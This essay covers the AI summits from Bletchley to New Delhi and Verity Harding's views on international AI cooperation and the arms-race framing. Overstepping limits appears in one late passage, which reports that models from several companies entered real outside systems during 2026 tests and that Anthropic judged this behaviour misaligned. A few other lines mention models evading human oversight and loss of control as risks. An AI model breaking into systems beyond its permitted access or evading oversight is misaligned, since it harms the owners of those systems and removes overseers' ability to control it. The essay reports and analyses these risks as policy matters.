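# Verity Harding on the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and the summits that followed

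## What were the AI summits, and who is Verity Harding?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and the most recent ended in New Delhi in February 2026. Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist. She was the first global head of public policy at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, and now directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. She writes and speaks about how countries might cooperate on AI and who should have a say in it. Every summit host has had to answer the same questions, at least by choosing an agenda and a guest list.

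### Frontier AI and the Bletchley agenda

The UK chose a narrow subject for its summit, which it called frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a briefing from the weeks before the event, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. General-purpose models differ from narrow AI, which does one task or a small set of them. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model at the frontier in November 2023 would be far behind it now. The government admitted that it was still working out where the frontier lay.

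Officials wanted the summit to concentrate on two kinds of harm from these models. One was misuse, for instance by someone who gets a model's help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, meaning that an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. (They left room for a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, on the grounds that nobody could be sure which sort of AI would turn out riskiest.)

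The UK government left out everything else partly because much more powerful models might arrive soon, and even their builders found it hard to predict what they would be able to do. It accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate jobs on a large scale, but it thought existing international processes and each country's own policymaking were the best places to deal with those problems. It named the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, along with the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the government acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that many wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier ones.

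### Who came to Bletchley, and what they agreed

The organisers planned for about 100 people. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, expected a roughly even split between cabinet ministers, heads of leading AI companies, academics and civil society representatives, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Civil society here means charities, campaign groups, unions and other bodies outside government and business. Clifford said the number was low because the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion. Company places would go to firms building the most powerful models.

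About 150 representatives attended, by the UK government's count, though later accounts often repeat the planned figure. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees by organisation, without personal names. Besides the UK, it lists 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". That last group includes the Royal Society and the RAND Corporation as well as the Algorithmic Justice League, so its size is a poor guide to how many campaigners attended. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

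China's invitation was contentious. There had been recent accusations of Chinese spying in the British parliament, and UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* called China's attendance one of the biggest questions about the event. Viscount Camrose, a minister responsible for AI policy, told UKTN that excluding the world's second-largest AI power would be more worrying than inviting it. China sent a government delegation, and the attendee list also includes Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

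On the first day, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They made unenforceable commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop policies to address them, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

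The second day's agreement was more practical and had fewer parties. Ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists all the parties, and China is not among them, although it had joined the summit's statement of shared concern.

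Bletchley also led to the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models and research their safety, and to an international scientific report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize), to lead the report, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. Participants put off the harder proposals. Several people suggested that companies' voluntary promises would eventually have to become law, and some discussed requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it.

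### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Each later host changed the event's name, and its purpose changed as well.

| Summit | Dates and host | Purpose | Size | Who signed the final statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023, UK | Risks of frontier AI | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, South Korea with the UK | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 50 governments and organisations on the official list | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither text |
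| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025, France | Adoption of AI, investment, wider access | More than 1,000 people | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China. The US and UK refused |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026, India | Practical uses and inclusive growth | 600,000 recorded participants | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China and the UK |

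The Seoul summit stayed closest to the original idea. Leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, but much of the detail still concerned extreme risks. In the ministers' statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments agreed to decide when a model's risks would count as severe. Their examples were a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. Sixteen companies, at least one of them Chinese, signed separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

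China took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreements, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration listed the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has nine entries for academia and civil society, compared with 46 for Bletchley six months earlier. The list may be incomplete, since it omits Chile and Kenya, which signed the ministers' statement, but a few omissions would not explain such a large drop.

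The main change of direction came in Paris. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described a deliberate turn from managing risk to promoting the use of AI. President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic event that would draw money to France, and he announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. The French also invited far more people, from over 100 countries. Caroli judged that safety had all but vanished from the official documents, though people still discussed it actively at the side events. Her judgment is slightly too strong for the final statement, which, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, credits Bletchley and Seoul with advancing cooperation on safety and includes a short passage on trust. However, the statement offers no new measures against the risks of frontier AI and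 deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the environment.

The US and the UK both declined to sign the statement, for largely different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. According to Caroli, the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn Europe against hasty regulation. China signed the statement. Counts of the signatories vary, probably because some joined late. The Canadian text lists 58 countries and two regional bodies, CSIS gives a total of 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64.

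Bengio's team published its first full report a week before the Paris meeting. Days after the meeting, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series hosted by a country in the Global South, and the first that people could attend without an invitation. The figure of 600,000 participants that Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo cite in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) is therefore hard to compare with the delegate counts at Bletchley and Paris. Alanoca and Okolo also pointed out that being able to attend did not mean having influence, because the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology chief executives appeared. The Indian government presented the summit as a chance for middle powers, countries other than the US and China with significant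 influence in AI, to shape the technology's future. Harding would also like such countries to form a coalition.

The New Delhi Declaration won the widest support of the four final statements. The US and China both endorsed it, and The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also listed the UK among the endorsers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the agreement nonbinding. Three more countries later joined, bringing the total to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*.

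That breadth seems to have left the declaration with less content. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found no mention of frontier AI in the declaration and described much of its language as aspirational phrasing from earlier UN resolutions. The companies' new promises were also milder than those from Seoul. They concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, whereas the Seoul signatories had promised not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below a set limit. IAPS noted that several of those signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, so the stronger text had not always improved companies' conduct. The American delegation endorsed the declaration while openly rejecting global governance of AI, which suggests that Washington did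 not expect the text to constrain it.

As of April 2026 the plan was for Switzerland to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Verity Harding

Harding came to AI through British politics. She was a special adviser (a political appointee) to Nick Clegg, then deputy prime minister, and worked on national security. ACOBA (2013), the committee that vets the jobs people take after leaving government, published its approval in June 2013 for her to become a public policy manager at Google UK. She later headed Google's security policy in Europe, dealing with online extremism and encryption, and then moved to DeepMind.

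At DeepMind she co-founded a unit to study the ethics and social effects of AI. She also helped found the Partnership on AI, an independent body that brings companies together with other groups. According to the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, she belonged in 2018 and 2019 to the OECD's network of AI experts, which drew up the first AI principles agreed between governments. The UK later assigned the harms it kept off the Bletchley agenda to other forums, including the OECD, where she already had first-hand experience.

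Sources differ on when Harding's time at DeepMind ended. WSB's *Verity Harding*, a speakers' agency profile, lists her as head of policy from 2016 to 2021. The University of Cambridge credits her with "a decade at Alphabet", Google's parent company, which would run to about 2023 if she started in 2013. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, an undated page, may explain the gap, because it describes her as a researcher at Cambridge on secondment from DeepMind. Most likely, she gave up the policy job in 2021 but remained an employee for some time afterwards, and "a decade" is a round number. None of the three sources gives the date she left the company.

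Princeton University Press published her book *AI Needs You* on 12 March 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In it she uses the histories of earlier technologies, such as the space race and the internet, to argue that people well beyond the technology industry should help decide the future of AI. She also gives talks against treating AI as an arms race between nations. The Bletchley attendee list does not make clear whether she went. It includes Google DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, but not the University of Cambridge.

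Harding also has a commercial interest in the field. She founded and runs Formation Advisory, a consultancy, and on her website's *Biography* page she describes her work there as advising "the world's leading companies and public leaders on AI strategy". One of the firm's testimonials is from an adviser to Clegg, Harding's former boss, who was by then president of global affairs at Meta. The adviser thanks the firm for guidance to Meta's policy leadership, including help with "impactful messaging". Another testimonial is from OpenAI's head of UK policy. Meta and OpenAI both attended Bletchley and joined the testing plan, so some of Harding's comments on governments and AI developers concern at least one company that has taken her firm's advice. The testimonials are undated, so it is unclear whether any of that work overlapped with the summits.

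## What did Harding say about Bletchley's agenda and who should be heard?

No public comment by Harding on the Bletchley summit has come to light. The closest is an interview about AI and international politics that her university published on 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened. She did not mention the summit in it, but she criticised several habits of AI diplomacy, and some of those criticisms seem to fit Bletchley. In later interviews about her book, she discussed the most extreme warnings about AI and who is entitled to an opinion on the technology. She did not connect any of these remarks to the summit, so any link is an inference.

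### The interview of 1 November 2023

In the University of Cambridge's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), Harding objected to the growing belief that AI is a national security battle that somebody has to win. She thought this view set AI against countries' other aims and harmed scientific research, which does best when people collaborate. She said she was not naive about the importance of national security, but she wanted to start from human rights and thought building them into AI could help countries cooperate.

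Harding blamed politicians for some of the lack of progress. AI had been a significant subject in international politics since about 2017, she said, but the egos and priorities of governments and leaders often got in the way. She wanted governments to make better use of existing institutions instead of creating many new ones. She gave the example of the OECD's network of AI experts, which she had belonged to. The G20 adopted the network's AI standard in 2019.

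Harding also said that the people most affected by AI, not just those building it, should inform any diplomatic agreement. She suggested asking why people see AI so negatively and single it out as a geopolitical tool, where that story came from and who benefits from it. She thought a UN treaty on AI was unlikely, but countries could still work together on using AI in climate science, for instance, or refuse to accept its worst abuses, such as lethal autonomous weapons (which choose and attack targets without a human decision). Neither topic was a main subject at Bletchley.

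Her remarks on institutions and on affected people are the easiest to apply to the summit. The UK had started a new process with a small guest list, and it had drawn up a separate list, with nine AI developers on it, for the second day's talks on testing models. Harding would probably have had doubts about both decisions. Her remark about egos is harder to apply. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the summit a lot of personal attention, but that does not show that his ego got in the way, and the countries did reach an agreement. Her question about AI's negative image is ambiguous. She mentioned fear of the technology and rivalry between countries in the same sentence, and may have meant either.

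Bletchley could be used to support either side of the argument over national security. The government invited China despite opposition at home, which fits Harding's wish for cooperation, but it kept China out of the talks on testing models. The week after the summit, Matt Clifford told MPs that he and his colleagues had always planned it this way, according to the transcript of evidence in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Ministers from all 28 countries could attend one set of meetings on the second day, while Sunak chaired another for "like-minded" countries only. Clifford denied any disagreement with China. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that such intrusive testing required countries that already cooperated on security.

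### Who should be heard

Harding has been more explicit about who should take part in decisions on AI. She told a podcast run by 1Password, a password-management company, that lacking technical knowledge does not make a person's opinion on AI less valid. According to Marshall's *Who's responsible for AI?*, an undated write-up of the interview, she added that such knowledge sometimes does not help in deciding whether society should accept a particular use of AI. She complained of "gate-keeping" that discourages people from getting involved. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a short summary of her book, Harding argued that everyone has a part to play in how AI develops because politics and culture determine whose research gets money and how a society regulates the results.

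Her view is clearer from one of her historical examples, the British inquiry into IVF and embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. According to the BCG Henderson Institute's undated podcast page, *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, Harding discussed why a philosopher had led the work and how Britain's rules became a gold standard by taking the politics out of the technology. At Bletchley, by contrast, the UK put a computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio, in charge of the international scientific report, and Clifford expected its panel to consist largely of academics. The comparison is imperfect, because Warnock's committee recommended policy and Bengio's panel was told not to. But none of Bletchley's main outcomes gave a non-specialist a role like Warnock's.

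Some attendees made a similar complaint during the summit. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), twelve organisations and individual experts said that the organisers had invited only a small subset of the civil society groups working on AI. They said that even those present could not speak for all the communities AI affects, and that future talks needed more people from outside the Global North. They also warned that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the "primary experts" could concentrate power further and lead to unsuitable rules. Harding did not sign, but her remarks that day about builders and affected people were close to theirs. Chinasa Okolo, who did sign, later criticised the New Delhi summit on similar grounds.

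People outside the summit were harsher. Two days before it opened, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that the meeting would achieve little with such a narrow guest list. That week's AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and around the UK, was partly an attempt to hear from a wider range of people. Its organisers opened the discussions to the public and included a People's Panel on AI, a kind of citizens' jury, which reviewed the Fringe and the outcomes of the summit. Its members asked for a system of AI governance that put citizens at the heart of decisions. The panel was probably the closest thing to Harding's approach that week, but it was separate from the governments' negotiations.

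Emran Mian, a senior official in the UK's technology department, told MPs that some of the reporting about excluded groups had been "slightly overdone". He said the government had talked beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, a trade body. He also said the civil society groups at Bletchley did not all belong to one camp, and that commentators had greatly exaggerated the split between people worried about present harms and those worried about existential risks.

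He was at least partly right about the split. The signatories of the joint statement included both the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and they agreed on a call for regulation. But a range of opinions among the guests does not address the complaint that there were too few of them, or meet Harding's condition that the people most affected should inform the diplomacy. The signatories' examples were workers whose pay depends on an algorithm and people whose benefits depend on an automated decision. The Royal Society and techUK do not obviously represent either group.

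### Was frontier risk the right subject?

Harding's views on the agenda are harder to establish, because she has criticised talk of human extinction but not the UK's broader idea of frontier risk. In the 1Password interview she called conversations about AI causing extinction "very unhelpful" and thought they tended to obscure both more pressing concerns and some of the technology's exciting potential. At DeepMind she had wanted people to stop picturing the Terminator and think of AI as a tool, with realistic problems such as bias, accountability, security and safety. She also recalled that she had warned before ChatGPT appeared that deepfakes could damage democracy, and that politicians had responded little.

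This is not a rejection of the whole Bletchley agenda. A criminal using a model to plan a cyber attack is the kind of security problem she considers realistic. Loss of control is closer to the stories she dislikes, though a system can escape its operators' control without threatening to wipe anyone out. At most, one can infer that she would have given the extreme scenarios less prominence.

Other critics were blunter. In an article he co-wrote that month, *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, von Thun complained that the summit fixated on "far-fetched" existential risks and gave big technology companies more of a hearing than civil society. Peta Masters, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Those developers are one possible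 answer to Harding's question about whom the negative story of AI serves. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the motive doesn't settle whether the risk is real.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had offered Harding her job there, defended the agenda. ITPro Today reported that he considered understanding the longer-term risk of superintelligent AI just as important as dealing with bias and disinformation. He wanted people to discuss the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) well before it arrived.

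Clifford's argument depended more on timing than on superintelligence. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment behind them. Larger investments generally produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor. Clifford doubted that commercial pressure would allow such a delay again, and said private companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly.

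This is a good argument for dealing with frontier models quickly, but not for leaving other harms until later, and Clifford did not claim that it was. He rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks, and told the committee that a biased AI system was a safety risk. He also denied that the summit had excluded bias. At one roundtable, staff from the new AI Safety Institute demonstrated that a model gave people less ambitious advice if it received cues that they were working class. Clifford did accept that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and he said that one of the big questions it had left open was whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues at all.

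Besides a session on present harms, the civil society attendees wanted governments to enforce existing laws and then pass new ones, with compulsory independent testing and legal liability when things went wrong. They said a decade of evidence already justified this. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, also called for immediate action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, Quartz reported. Sunak preferred to understand the technology before regulating it.

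The government defended the agenda by saying that other bodies and policies would deal with the harms it left out. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, was sceptical. He noted that the US planned to have its own safety institute issue guidance to regulators on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination. The UK had a standard for public bodies to report how they used algorithms, but it was voluntary, and by Clark's count it had produced only six reports in more than a year. Mian replied that existing regulators had the powers they needed, and gave the example of the Information Commissioner, who had taken enforcement action over data protection. Even so, six reports is so few that the critics seem to have had some reason not to rely on the government's other channels.

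Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that critics were comparing Bletchley with an event that would never have happened, because the real alternative was no summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he attributed some of the hostility to a British habit of cynicism about anything ministers announce. His argument works well against people who dismissed the whole summit, but it is weaker against the civil society attendees, who wanted changes the government could have made while still holding it, such as a different balance of guests.

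Later events have strengthened the case for the UK's choice of subject. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judged its own models' behaviour misaligned. It is now difficult to call loss of control far-fetched, at least in this limited form. But the incidents provide little evidence about extinction, so they do not refute Harding's actual complaint. They also give some support to the civil society attendees, who said at Bletchley that studying AI safety in laboratory settings would not be enough.

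### New processes or existing ones

The organisers had a better answer to Harding's point about institutions. Clifford acknowledged that AI was already on the agenda at the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, but said that an international meeting centred on AI safety was new. He also worried that UN processes traditionally took a long time, whereas the countries at Bletchley had agreed to meet again in six months. Mian said the same ministers and civil servants worked on both the summit and the G7's AI process, which helped keep the two consistent.

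Most of the practical work at Bletchley did not duplicate the OECD's. The testing plan was meant to let officials find out whether an unreleased model could help somebody carry out a cyber attack, and the principles that Harding's expert network drew up give them no way to do that. Bengio's report had a different purpose. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, because countries would find it easier to agree on policy if they first agreed on the evidence.

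The Bletchley Declaration overlapped more with earlier efforts. Clifford emphasized that the US and China had both signed it. But both countries belong to the G20, which had adopted the OECD standard four years earlier, so they had already agreed on AI principles through an existing institution. The declaration was new because they agreed on the risks of frontier AI in particular.

The later summits make Harding's advice look better. Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings on the basis that these would be AI safety summits, although he accepted that the hosts would decide. France then turned its summit towards investment and the use of AI. Each host could change the purpose because the series had no permanent organisation or fixed mandate, and the OECD would have been harder to redirect. The Paris summit also took up AI's effects on jobs, which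 the UK had deliberately left to existing bodies in 2023, so the risk of duplicating their work was greater in Paris than at Bletchley.

The AI Safety Institute is the main difficulty for Harding's view. The government created this new institution because officials did not want to rely on companies to check their own models. Mian told the committee that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, with the same level of funding promised until the end of the decade. That gave it staff and a budget that did not depend on the next summit host. Harding had objected to "lots of new institutions", not to every new one, and she might accept a national testing body as an exception.

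## What kind of international cooperation does Harding want, and do the summits provide it?

Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, but she wants them to cooperate on specific problems and to give countries other than the US and China a real say. She first argued for this from the history of earlier technologies. In 2026 she argued more directly against treating AI as an arms race that either the US or China has to win.

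### The Outer Space Treaty

Her main example of cooperation between rivals is the UN's Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the US and the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but does not cover missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. It also prohibits countries from claiming the moon as territory and leaves every country free to explore space.

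Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, presented the treaty's limited scope as a strength. The drafters did not wait until they could predict every problem, so a basic legal framework existed before anyone walked on the moon. She accepted that the treaty has aged, since its drafters had not expected space travel to become so cheap or companies such as SpaceX to take it up.

With AI that problem exists from the start, because private companies build the leading models. A treaty can still apply to companies through their governments, as the 1967 text does by making each country responsible for its private operators in space, but the governments have to be willing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a conscious American decision not to regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body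 to regulate it, and the order that President Trump signed in June only invited some developers to submit powerful models for review before release.

Checking that countries kept their promises would be harder too, because a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy and run in secret, while governments can watch each other's rocket launches. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, expects China to cheat. NIPP (2026) argued that Beijing favours AI arms control because the rule of law would hold Americans to the agreement, while the Communist Party made sure that nobody in China obeyed it. Inspectors might find it easier to check hardware, because chip factories and power stations are difficult to hide. Ferguson includes the number of advanced chip factories and the supply of electricity in his list of constraints on the AI race. However, an agreement to keep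 powerful AI abilities in a few hands might not last long. Ferguson cites an estimate by Anthropic that open models and foreign developers would match Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, within six to 18 months.

The countries that signed the space ban also gave up little, since missiles on the ground could already do most of what warheads in orbit could. Few governments would consider giving up advanced AI such a small sacrifice.

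Harding does not expect a UN treaty on AI. In 2020 she used the space treaty to answer people in the field who doubted that countries could agree even on general principles. Arguing that they could is more modest than predicting a treaty, and the differences between AI and space weaken that argument much less.

### The Warnock Committee

Her other model is the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into IVF. Harding credits it with building agreement among scientists and the public on ethical principles, which gave researchers a secure basis for further work. She thinks this required government guidance.

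Warnock is hard to apply internationally because it was a national exercise, in which a single parliament could turn the committee's advice into law without any rival power's consent. It was also slow, with six years between the committee's report in 1984 and the law in 1990, long enough for many generations of AI models. Still, several other countries later copied the committee's 14-day limit on growing embryos for research, so a national decision can have international effects without a treaty. Warnock is probably most useful as a guide to how a country could decide what it wants from AI before its ministers go to a summit.

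Harding has also drawn up four principles for AI, which the BCG Henderson Institute lists as peaceful intent, embracing limitations, purpose over profit and societal trust. The first two are easy to recognise in the space treaty, and the last in Warnock.

### The case against the arms race

On 29 June 2026, Harding's Cambridge project published its first essay anthology, Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Its contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman, the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono, and Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the special envoys for the Paris summit. Nine days later, WIRED published Khalili's interview with Harding, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026).

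Harding considers competition between countries inevitable, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a news brief on the anthology. The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* quotes her as saying there is "some truth" in the arms race story, but she objects to what the story leads governments to do.

She told Khalili that two groups had promoted it. One sincerely believed that democracies should control AI because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The other opposed regulation and found China a convenient bogeyman. There is plenty of evidence that the second group exists. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, collected examples from a campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, including a lobbyist's warning that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Ferguson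 reports that a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and a venture capital firm makes a similar argument about China, and has raised more than $125 million in a year. When Trump postponed his order on AI in May, he said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Harding is less convincing about when the change happened. She said ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 drew attention to AI while the pandemic was closing borders and the war in Ukraine was making people think about weapons. In her account, the idea of an AI arms race then quickly became accepted wisdom. But in her 2020 essay she had already complained that people saw the politics of AI as an "arms-race" and a "new cold war". ChatGPT probably introduced a mass audience to a story that specialists had been telling for years.

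Her central claim is that believing in the AI race makes it real. In her essay, which Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes at length, she reasons that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly. Because nobody knows where the finish line is, their only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Rivals who see this behaviour have good reason to copy it. Harding doubts that there is a finish line, as does Lawfare. She cites the space race as a precedent, telling the University of Cambridge that it grew out of a misleading story about American and Soviet missiles. Freedman's essay adds that domestic pressure can drive such contests as much as real strategic need.

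She would like policymakers to compare AI to the Space Race instead, although that was also a race. In 2020 she credited President Kennedy's promise to reach the moon within the decade with spurring governments to make policy for space. Competitive language evidently did not prevent a treaty then. How much leaders think they would lose by coming second may matter more. The Soviet Union could survive losing the race to the moon. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said of AI that if America doesn't win, "it's game over", and a government that believes this has little reason to share anything.

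Harding also called the major AI laboratories complicit. She said that by presenting AI as uniquely powerful, they suggest that only they have the answer and only they should be in charge. In its policy statement of May 2026, as Ferguson describes it, Anthropic urged the US to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly by stopping Chinese firms from extracting American firms' innovations. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but the framing also suits the company because the policy would protect its business. An essay published in July by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that companies also contribute to the idea of a race between countries through their own rivalry. The leading firms are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and observers mistakenly project that fight onto countries.

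If nothing changes, Harding expects governments to take too much control of AI. She also expects the systems to be less safe because countries will have failed to cooperate on security, food supplies or disease. Smaller countries would become "vassal states" of one superpower or the other. Khalili noted that the Trump administration had just effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest model from the market. This fits Harding's prediction about control, though a government could also do this out of concern for safety.

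### A coalition of middle powers

Harding proposes a coalition of middle powers as the remedy, and gave Khalili the example of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. Each would contribute something different, such as India's scale, Britain's researchers and start-ups, or Canada's critical minerals, and together they would have more leverage than any has alone. She still called domestic AI capacity in Europe and the UK very important, but thought it unrealistic for every country to make everything itself.

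Harding had this idea before the summits began. In 2020 she complained that people undervalued ties between the UK, Canada and France, and the role of Japan and Africa.

Harding's colleague Siyi Liu argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) that fairly small countries might have leverage because they control parts of the long supply chain AI depends on. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require. Liu wants countries with complementary strengths to form small, trusting groups in which each depends on the others and none can easily bully the rest.

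This supports Harding's general idea more than her particular list. The Netherlands is not one of her six countries, and neither is Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips. Liu's example of such leverage backfiring is also a problem for the list, because it involves two countries on it. Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. So a country may lose its leverage by using it, and the trust that Liu considers essential can't be assumed, even between countries on Harding's list.

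Dependence on American companies is a further problem. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, from February 2026, argued that middle powers must now build international safety frameworks, but must do so alongside the Silicon Valley firms that dominate their technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) was a little more hopeful. It accepted that no middle power could match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argued that together they could preserve meaningful choice. This is a more limited and more plausible aim than changing how the superpowers behave. A coalition could bargain over its members' access to models and terms of use, but would find it much harder to make an American or Chinese laboratory slow down.

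### What if the rivalry is real?

The strongest reply to Harding is that the US and China are dangerous rivals, and describing their rivalry with a better metaphor would not change that. Ferguson makes this case, though he is not enthusiastic about the race. In his account, the US has better chips and stronger models, and its declared strategy is "global AI dominance". For a time it also had Mythos, when China had nothing comparable. China's leaders could reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack, and Ferguson thinks they might act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, and through them the island's chip industry.

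Ferguson proposes arms control between the two superpowers. He wants them to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. The middle powers hardly feature in this plan. He mentions that Europe has only one real AI company, Mistral, whose best model ranked 114th on the table he consulted.

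Harding considers comparisons with nuclear arms control counterproductive, but her favourite treaty was partly an arms control agreement, and it worked because the two superpowers accepted it. For the most dangerous capabilities, that precedent supports Ferguson's approach at least as well as hers.

Some of Ferguson's evidence supports Harding, however. He thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated the importance of AI in the American war against Iran, and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. This resembles Harding's claim that a story about AI can create the rivalry it describes. Ferguson also wants Washington to show restraint, and says its antagonistic posture undermines Trump's conciliatory statements. Both could be partly right, because the rivalry has causes that new language won't remove, but the way leaders talk about it can make an agreement harder to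 reach.

### How the later summits compare

Harding has made no known remarks on the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits, so any comparison with her aims is an inference. All four host countries are among the six she named for a coalition, so the choice of hosts, at least, appears to fit the cooperation she wants.

The Seoul summit came closest to the Outer Space Treaty in substance, because governments agreed to work out specific limits for severe risks. All six of Harding's countries backed the ministers' statement. China did not, so the agreement lacked the acceptance by rivals that she most admires in the treaty. She presumably would not have liked the shorter list of civil society guests either.

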